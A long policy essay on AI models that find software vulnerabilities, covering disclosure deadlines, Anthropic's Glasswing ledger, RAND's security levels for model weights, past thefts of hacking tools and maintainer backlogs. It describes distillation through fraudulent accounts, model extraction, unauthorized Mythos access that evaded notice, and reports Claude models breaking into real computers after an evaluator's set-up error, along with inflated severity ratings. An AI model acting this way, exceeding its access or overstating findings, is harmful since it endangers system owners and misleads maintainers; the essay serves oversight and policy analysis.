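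Some evidence suggests that the rediscovery rate is rising. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) cites the same concern as a reason for shorter deadlines at Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for zero-days. The team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year.

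AI could also cause many withheld flaws to be rediscovered at about the same time. Human researchers have different habits and look in different places, so they rediscover flaws gradually. Two similar models may find many of the same ones. If one model found all 1,000 flaws, the release of a comparable model could expose hundreds of them in a few weeks. The best time to review a withheld flaw may therefore be when a strong new model comes out, however recent the last review was.

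### A developer's private stock

Jason Healey, a former White House cybersecurity official, estimated in 2016 that the US government kept dozens of zero-days, probably not hundreds or thousands. An AI company can now hold far more. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings after an outside check and another 3,225 directly to maintainers without one.

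That leaves about 4,100 flaws that the firms had confirmed but Anthropic had not reported, though some may duplicate known bugs. The company blames limited capacity, and there is no sign that it wants to use the flaws. But people running the software are equally exposed whether a flaw is waiting to be reported or a government is withholding it. Anthropic also decides which maintainers to tell first and when to tell everyone else, and these decisions are similar to those an equities board makes.

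Anthropic does offer one form of accountability that no government matches. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but changing even one letter of the details would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one published earlier. The ledger of these hashes had 7,349 entries in early November. Before the maintainer hears of the flaw, readers see only the hash and a date. Once the report has gone out, Anthropic adds the flaw's severity and the date of discovery, and when the disclosure period ends it names the project and the type of bug.

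The hash proves that Anthropic had settled the details by the time it posted the entry, but not that the earlier date in the entry is correct, since that date comes from the company's own records. No one can tell from the ledger whether it is complete, because a flaw that Anthropic never entered would leave no trace.

Both Anthropic and Project Zero shortened their deadlines in November 2026. A vendor's deadline runs from the day it receives the report.

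| Policy | Time before disclosure | Extra wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | None |

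Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains several exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic can allow more time for unusually difficult fixes. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, with a possible seven more. If a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It also tries to agree on a pace before sending one project many reports.

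Project Zero has moved away from this kind of judgement. It will publish a flaw on the deadline whether or not a fix exists, with exceptions for cases such as flaws already under attack. Its old policy required it to negotiate with vendors over whether a bug was really fixed, and Silvanovich writes that this was becoming unmanageable as the number of reports grew. Project Zero also ignores severity when setting deadlines, because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely an attacker is to find it. Anthropic, by contrast, sets longer deadlines for less serious flaws.

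Silvanovich and Anthropic also disagree about whether to withhold a flaw's details once a patch is out. Silvanovich thinks attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so withholding the details creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still wants to give users time to update. Kenna's older data on public exploits supports waiting, but Kenna collected it before attackers could use a capable model to analyse a patch. A short wait may still hold back attackers who have no such model.

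Vendors told Project Zero that cutting its deadline to 30 days immediately could backfire. They might rush to fix the flaws it had reported while neglecting worse ones reported by others, or decide that the deadline was impossible and stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead leaves timelines open-ended by default, which is easier on maintainers but gives outsiders no date to hold the company to.

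A published deadline does little to constrain a company that is free to miss it. Within three weeks of the dashboard's launch, the security firm VulnCheck counted 10 findings that Anthropic had not disclosed by the 90-day deadline, and 168 more that would reach it in the following month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been safer for users, but Anthropic set both the original deadline and the new one, and nobody else was in a position to object.

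### Calls for public rules

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) accepted that the company was trying to act responsibly but objected to a private firm deciding alone which parts of the world's critical infrastructure get help first. It called for structured access for a wider range of researchers, arguing that fifty companies cannot replace the knowledge of specialists in, for example, medical devices.

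Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, also began with a rule much like the American exception for non-disclosure agreements. Partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, Quartz (2026) reported. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the change came amid political pressure, including a letter from Congressman Josh Gottheimer to Anthropic's chief executive. The episode shows that a contract can determine who hears about a flaw before any disclosure policy applies, and that a developer can quickly remove such a restriction if it wants to.

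Other proposals would give governments a larger role. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article in which Melissa Hathaway, who led cybersecurity policy under two American presidents, called for national and international coordination of disclosure and patching. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects findings from government and industry and ranks them by urgency. It mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had promised too much, but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

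At launch the administration had not named the agency that would run Gold Eagle or explained how it would protect the data. The Department of Defense, which contains the NSA, takes part. Without a firm barrier between the clearinghouse and the NSA, American government hackers could get the same early look at flaws that China's rule gives the Chinese state. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a company might reasonably hesitate to hand over thousands of unpatched flaws before it knows who can read them.

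The equities process may also need to change. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that AI will soon find far more flaws than the present American system can handle. Daniel's view carries some weight because he oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

### Does the comparison hold for access to a model?

An equities board decides whether to disclose one flaw at a time, so it can find out which products contain the flaw and estimate what a fix would achieve. A developer deciding who may use an exploit-finding model cannot answer those questions, because nobody has found the flaws yet and the user may choose the software later. The developer has to ask about the applicant instead, including which systems they are responsible for and whether they can fix what they find.

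The decisions also differ in how easily someone can undo them. A government that withholds a flaw can disclose it later, but it cannot take a disclosure back. A developer can close a hosted account, so it can reasonably approve some applicants on less evidence than a board would want before disclosing a flaw. Publishing a model's weights is as permanent as disclosing a flaw, but no patch follows to end the danger.

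The board's case-by-case procedure also cannot handle the volume. Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws from about a year of discoveries. A board that met monthly would have to consider more than 400 at each meeting, as well as any applications for access. Ordinary cases need fixed rules that staff can apply quickly, so that a board can focus on setting those rules and hearing disputes.

Written criteria should transfer well from decisions about disclosing flaws to decisions about AI access. If a developer publishes its reasons for approving or refusing applicants, a rejected hospital can point to the criterion it meets, and outsiders can notice when a large customer gets in without meeting it. The criteria should cover every route to the model, including private contracts. Otherwise the developer would leave the same gap that let the FBI keep its iPhone method out of review.

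The same is true of including people with opposing interests in the decision. A developer's sales staff gain from wider access, while its security staff will be blamed for misuse. Neither group represents a small open-source project that has no access while other people search its code for flaws. An outside maintainer could argue for that project, and someone who investigates attacks could argue for tighter limits. The American board is a weak model here, since every member works for the government and its secretariat is run by one of the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret.

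Restrictions should be reviewed more than once a year, and also whenever a comparable model becomes available elsewhere, because they then protect less. Reports need to include cases that were not approved. A developer could publish how many organisations applied, how many it refused and why, and how many it admitted outside the normal rules, without naming any of them. It could also publish hashes of the individual records, as Anthropic does for flaws, so that an auditor could later check that nobody had changed them.

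## What if the model, or access to it, is stolen?

Rules about who may use an exploit-finding model bind only the people who ask for access. Others can still steal the model or an approved user's login. Strategic Cyber had to send Cobalt Strike to its customers, and criminals cracked it. Spy agencies and security firms guard their hacking tools much more closely than Strategic Cyber could, but several have still lost them.

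### Four stolen arsenals

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA. Nobody has publicly explained how the group got them. The most harmful was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It needed no action from the victim, so a malicious program could use it to spread from machine to machine.

Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. WannaCry, ransomware that spreads by itself, appeared on 12 May. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study on preventing the theft of AI models. NotPetya followed on 27 June, destroying data at companies around the world and costing them more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed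 North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

The patch limited the harm, because anyone who had installed it was safe from EternalBlue itself. But WannaCry came only 59 days after the patch, and organisations in Kenna Security's later data took 53 days on average to install a patch. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, also limited the harm by luck when he registered a web address that appeared in WannaCry's code. The program stopped spreading wherever it could reach that address. NotPetya had no such address in its code, and it also stole passwords from the machines it infected, which let it spread to machines that had the patch.

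Outsiders probably had some of the NSA's tools even earlier. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group was using versions of them by March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have observed an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. If so, the NSA exposed those tools by using them, and better security at its offices would not have prevented that.

Joshua Schulte, a software engineer in the CIA's hacking unit, stole the agency's hacking tools in April 2016 by copying the unit's files. He gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them as "Vault 7" on 7 March 2017. A court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. The CIA's internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the files,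 and could only estimate that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

The leak did much less damage than EternalBlue, partly because WikiLeaks mostly released documents and held back working code, which gave companies such as Cisco time to look for the flaws the documents described. Another reason was that the CIA had kept the finished versions of its tools in a better protected folder, which the review thought the thief had probably not reached.

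FireEye, an American security company, announced on 8 December 2020 that state hackers had stolen the tools its red team used to test clients. The hackers had got in through a tampered update to SolarWinds Orion, a network management program. FireEye published more than 300 countermeasures, mainly signatures for detecting the tools, and a list of 16 known flaws to patch first. None of the tools relied on a zero-day. FireEye reported no sign that anyone had used them in an attack, but the hackers may not have needed them.

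The most recent case involved Peter Williams, who was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the American government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he took at least eight exploit components out of the company's secure network on a portable drive and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. The arrest ended the sales, but the buyer kept the exploits. Prosecutors did not name the products that the exploits attacked, so users of those products could not tell whether they were at risk.

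FireEye fared best because it noticed the theft early, knew exactly which tools had been stolen and could tell everyone how to recognise them. A developer whose exploit-finding model was stolen could announce the theft just as quickly, but lists of flaws and signatures would help little against a thief who could use the model to keep finding new flaws and writing new code.

### What can a thief take, and can the developer undo it?

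A thief who breaks into the developer's systems may be after the weights, a working login or the flaws the model has already found. Others can copy some of the model's skill without breaking in, by training another model on its answers.

| Loss | What the developer can do afterwards | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Warn defenders, and ask hosting sites to remove public copies | Recall a private copy or watch how the thief uses it |
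| Misuse of an account | Close the account, read its logs | Take back exploits the user has already saved |
| Findings | Warn software makers and speed up patches | Protect machines whose owners do not patch |
| Skill copied from answers | Block the accounts involved | Remove the skill from the other model |

Of these, only misuse of an account is close to reversible. The harm from stolen findings also shrinks as people install patches, but it could be serious at first. Anthropic would have to warn maintainers at once about all of the roughly 4,100 flaws it has confirmed but not yet reported, while the thief would need only a few good ones to start attacking. Companies that use the model on their own systems also hold findings, so the developer's security protects only some of them.

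Stolen weights are much worse because they are cheap to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief would still need suitable hardware, which for the largest models rules out most individuals but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

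Model weights have leaked before. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best. Both companies had given copies of the weights to outsiders, which hosted access avoids.

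### Copying a model through its answers

Training one model on another's answers is called *distillation*. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a hosted model by sending it a large number of requests and saving the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

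RAND separately lists *model extraction*, in which the attacker uses a model's answers to calculate some of its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, describes recovering the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That layer is a small part of a model, and the attack depended on technical details in OpenAI's answers that a developer can stop providing. Distillation is probably the bigger worry for exploit-finding models, since it needs only ordinary text.

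Someone trying to copy the model by training another on its answers would gain much more from a vetted account than from a public one. The public model, Claude Fable, should pass requests for exploits to a weaker model, whose answers are poor training material. A vetted account with the safeguards off would provide complete records of the model reading code, trying an attack, failing and trying again. Exploits are also unusually easy to check, because the copier can run each one in a test machine and keep only the records that ended in success.

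RAND's scheme includes limits on how many requests one account can make, but someone copying a model through 24,000 accounts can stay under them. A restricted programme has far fewer accounts, so each is easier to examine. But honest use of these models also looks like bulk collection. The search that found the old OpenBSD flaw, for example, took a thousand runs on one operating system.

Nobody seems to know how much skill at building exploits someone could gain by copying a model. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible attacks specific to AI are, and thought this uncertainty should worry anyone who wants assurances.

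### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the scale that AI companies and their critics now use to discuss theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, offering bribes, sending a job applicant who works for a spy agency, picking up the signals that a computer's electronics give off, and staging an armed break-in. Attackers had already used the great majority of these methods against real targets. Some cost very little, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into.

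The experts then scored how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND defined one security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step logins, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
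| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but not easily copy them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection except for models in service, eight layers |

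SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacking state puts in. The leading states can carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, and reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

An attacker needs only one route to the weights, so strong encryption does not help if somebody left a spare copy on a less secure server, and guards at the data centre don't stop a bribed engineer. RAND therefore recommends that a company fully implement the measures at one security level before it spends money on the next, though a company in a hurry may have to start the slow measures early.

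The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's scores were rough averages of such opinions, and the team warned that the scores may be too low for state hackers, since most of their activity never becomes public.

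Exploit-finding models may also have made the scale outdated. RAND requires four layers at SL4 partly because states have large stocks of zero-days, and it assumed lesser attackers do not. A criminal group with a model that finds zero-days cheaply would have one of the main advantages of a state, so SL3 might no longer stop it. The developer can use its model to search its own systems for flaws first, which should offset some of this advantage. But the first theft could make later ones easier, because the thief could use the stolen model to attack other developers.

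Like weights, training methods and know-how are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to them and lists 44 ways to take them. This knowledge is harder to contain than weights, because a spy can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A rival who learned how OpenAI made its cyber models more capable and more compliant could repeat the training on another model. RAND still thinks the problem is manageable, and that most leading developers may already be taking the measures at the report's lower levels.

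### Which level do the companies meet?

Anthropic first applied its own standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That month, it also amended the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insiders whom a state had compromised. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so the amended ASL-3 fell short of SL3 in at least this respect.

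Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It names RAND's SL4 only as a rough recommendation for the whole industry, to apply once AI can stand in for rare experts in designing biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic will not promise to meet the recommendation unless other developers do too, arguing that if careful developers stop to build defences while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

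The argument has some force when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief will target whichever company is easiest to steal from. It is weaker when one company is ahead. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, and during those months a thief could not have got the same ability elsewhere. The policy also has no capability threshold for hacking, so a jump in hacking ability does not by itself require tighter security.

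Google DeepMind does use RAND's scale. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that give hackers substantial help, and reserved SL3 and SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. SL2, as RAND defines it, does not cover theft by insiders, which is how the CIA and Trenchant lost their tools. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set its own security requirements for models rated High and did not translate them into RAND levels.

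All of these are targets or promises that the companies wrote themselves. No public audit appears to give any of the three a RAND level. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Keeping the details secret is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help thieves, but publishing only the level that an auditor had confirmed would reveal much less.

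### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme giving about fifty organisations access to it. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that people outside the programme had been using the model on the day it was announced. They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that looks for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

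One member of the group had a valid login through their job at a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group guessed the model's online address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, had revealed that pattern. The person told Bloomberg that the group had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models. According to the extracts on Slashdot, the group said it had avoided security work and asked for things like simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice.

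Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had no evidence that the activity had gone further or affected its own systems. Mythos launched on 7 April, and Bloomberg's source placed the first access on that day. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) instead puts both the launch and the access in February.

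In August, an Anthropic risk report described what is probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's summary, an outsider told the company in April that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. They had used models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. Nobody had taken model weights or customer data, or broken into the core network.

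The two weeks match the time between the launch and Bloomberg's article, and both accounts involve contractors and several models. But Bloomberg described a valid login and a guessed address, while Anthropic described a flaw and a stolen key. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also wrote on 23 April in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group still had access. That is hard to reconcile with a quick containment, unless the article repeated outdated information.

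The claim that the group did nothing harmful is also unconfirmed. It comes from somebody with an obvious reason to make it, and nobody has publicly reported how many people used the model or what they saved. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that the malicious hacking it had found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not Fable or Mythos. This is mildly reassuring, but the company had learned of the contractors' access from a tip, not from its own monitoring.

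David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but gave no evidence. The access in this case came through a supplier that tested models for Anthropic, so choosing partner companies more strictly would not have prevented it.

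Suppliers were a large gap in Anthropic's security. They, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access to the platforms where the company collected human feedback. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026. It later found that, for eleven months, an internal setting had switched off the platforms' biological weapons filters and the system that flagged messages for review. It reviewed the transcripts and found no clear misuse, but concluded that other undiscovered failures of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

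### Protections, and what they cost researchers

RAND's most basic advice is to keep few copies of the weights, on a small number of machines that the company controls and monitors. This is one of the cheaper measures, but research teams like to have a copy near their own computers. With fewer copies, they have to queue for approved machines and need longer to compare versions of a model or repeat an experiment elsewhere. A developer can reduce these delays by building good software for running experiments on the protected copy, which RAND thinks can greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

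Encryption protects a stored file, but a model normally has to be decrypted before it can run. *Confidential computing* keeps the key inside the hardware, which decrypts the model's weights only in a sealed part of the chip and only for approved software. An administrator who copied the encrypted file could not use it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the best next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Confidential computing also makes work harder for researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they need to see the numbers the chip hides, and every new tool they write would need approval first.

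Limiting how much data each server can send out slows the theft of weights while still letting answers through, because weights are huge and answers are small. The delay is much shorter if the thief controls many servers. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer runs the model on 1,000 servers, each of which may send out 4 kilobytes a second, or about a thousand tokens of text. A thief who controls one server would need almost 16 years to get the weights out, but one who controls all 1,000 would need less than six days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, at some loss of quality, would cut both times to a quarter.

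RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some said they would be extremely useful with almost no downside, while others said they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. How much they disrupt work probably depends on where they are applied. A server that only answers customers rarely needs to send out terabytes, but researchers sometimes move that much data, for example when they copy a partly trained model to another data centre, and they would need an exception each time.

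Insider controls are the most disputed. Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought this limit was neither necessary nor practical. Companies can also require two people to approve any sensitive action, monitor staff and test their honesty. These controls slow work down and can damage trust in a field where people are used to sharing ideas freely. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour. It also recommends that the industry extend such controls to chief executives. The Trenchant case supports this, because the thief was a senior manager.

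Suppliers' access should cover one model and one task, then expire, because contractors who test or rate models can reach systems that customers never see and may also run the model themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models without cyber safeguards broke into real computers after a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up connected them to the internet. Cutting off outside testers would remove this risk, but the developer would know less about its own models. Giving testers a separate permission for each model has much smaller drawbacks. If Bloomberg's account is right, that alone would have kept the Discord group out of Mythos Preview, because guessing the address would not have been enough.

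## What is gained by sharing the model with outside researchers, and what does each new user risk?

Each organisation with access to an exploit-finding model adds logins that somebody could steal or misuse. But it may also find flaws the developer would have missed, fix them sooner, or discover that the developer has misjudged the model. Most of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, because Anthropic publishes running totals for part of it and outsiders have examined those totals.

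### What Glasswing found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, it and roughly 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

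Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may have come from Mozilla's engineers getting better at this kind of search or searching more of the code.

Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000, because partners search their own code and can fix flaws without announcing them. Anthropic also did not explain who had rated the flaws as serious. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* to having to take the company's word, and thought there was something "fishy" about the data.

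Anthropic reported that its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that browsers would accept as genuine.

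From these rates Anthropic estimated that the scan had turned up nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That assumes the unchecked reports are as good as the checked ones, which may be wrong if the firms checked the most convincing ones first. The rates also don't cover the roughly 16,800 other findings, which the model had rated medium or low.

Anthropic did not need to share the model to run this scan. The partners' results are better evidence for sharing, since much of their code is private. Anthropic looks for flaws in closed-source software only where it has authorisation, under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy. Cloudflare could search its internal systems without handing them over to anyone, and its engineers already knew which systems mattered most.

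### The backlog of fixes

Maintainers have fixed only a small share of the open-source flaws. The table compares the first figures on Anthropic's public dashboard with those the company published in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
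| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of known patches partly to timing, since most reports were still within their 90-day deadline. It also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without an advisory. By November, timing could no longer fully explain the low number. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. That share is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic later found that some of its reports described the same bug.

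Anthropic admitted in May that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes bugs that were still unpatched.

The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. Maintainers had received another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The remaining entries were 1,654 duplicates, 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn and 193 that it had not yet reported.

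Garrity also wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. The backlog is real, but the figure of 15 is misleading. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 flaws were only part of the 629 that Anthropic counts as patched. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gave Anthropic's September total as 421, so by that measure maintainers had patched 208 more flaws in about two months.

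Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of the company's own. The many duplicates therefore don't support Garrity's inference that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Garrity's September article offers better evidence of the harm from delay, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

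His criticism of the severity ratings is better supported. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. An inflated rating wastes maintainers' time even when the bug is real, because they handle reports marked as serious first.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, so Garrity doubts that the flaws are much use to attackers. That may be true, but exploitation would also be low if private reporting worked and patches arrived in time. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, so it too has a commercial interest in the argument.

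### Would more access clear the backlog?

curl is a good place to see where the time goes. In November its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so that its suggested change would have created the very flaw it warned about.

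Forty-one of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but few of those problems mattered for security. This is partly because the curl team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks after the reports arrived. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting that deciding whether a bug is a security problem takes hours or even days per report, while fixing it is usually quick. Giving the model to more people who only find bugs would therefore create more work for maintainers like Stenberg, because each new finder would send reports to the same few people, and many would describe the same bugs.

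A new user who owns the code can fix it directly. Claude Security, an Anthropic product for companies that want to scan their own software, helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code without going through volunteers and a disclosure process. The customers were using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so the figure shows the value of an owner with staff to make repairs rather than that of Mythos Preview. By June, though, many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

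When maintainers assess a reported bug, the restricted model helps them more in deciding whether the bug exists than whether it matters. An exploit can show that a bug is real, and Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). But curl's maintainers also received code to reproduce their bugs, and they still had to decide whether an attacker could ever be in a position to trigger them.

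A developer can also share a model's findings without sharing the model. Maintainers who join Anthropic's OSS Scanner receive reports of flaws but no access to the exploit-finding model, so they have no login to it that an attacker could steal. Stolen reports would still be useful to an attacker until the flaws are fixed. Anthropic launched the service in October 2026 because it could not check the model's findings fast enough. It had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

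OSS Scanner drops the human check and leaves that work to maintainers who have agreed to do it. Professional testers reviewed 97 serious findings from an early version and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was wrong. These were the model's most serious findings, which may be why they were right so much more often than the mostly low-severity batch that curl received. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with serious, verified reports, which leaves out the projects that most need help.

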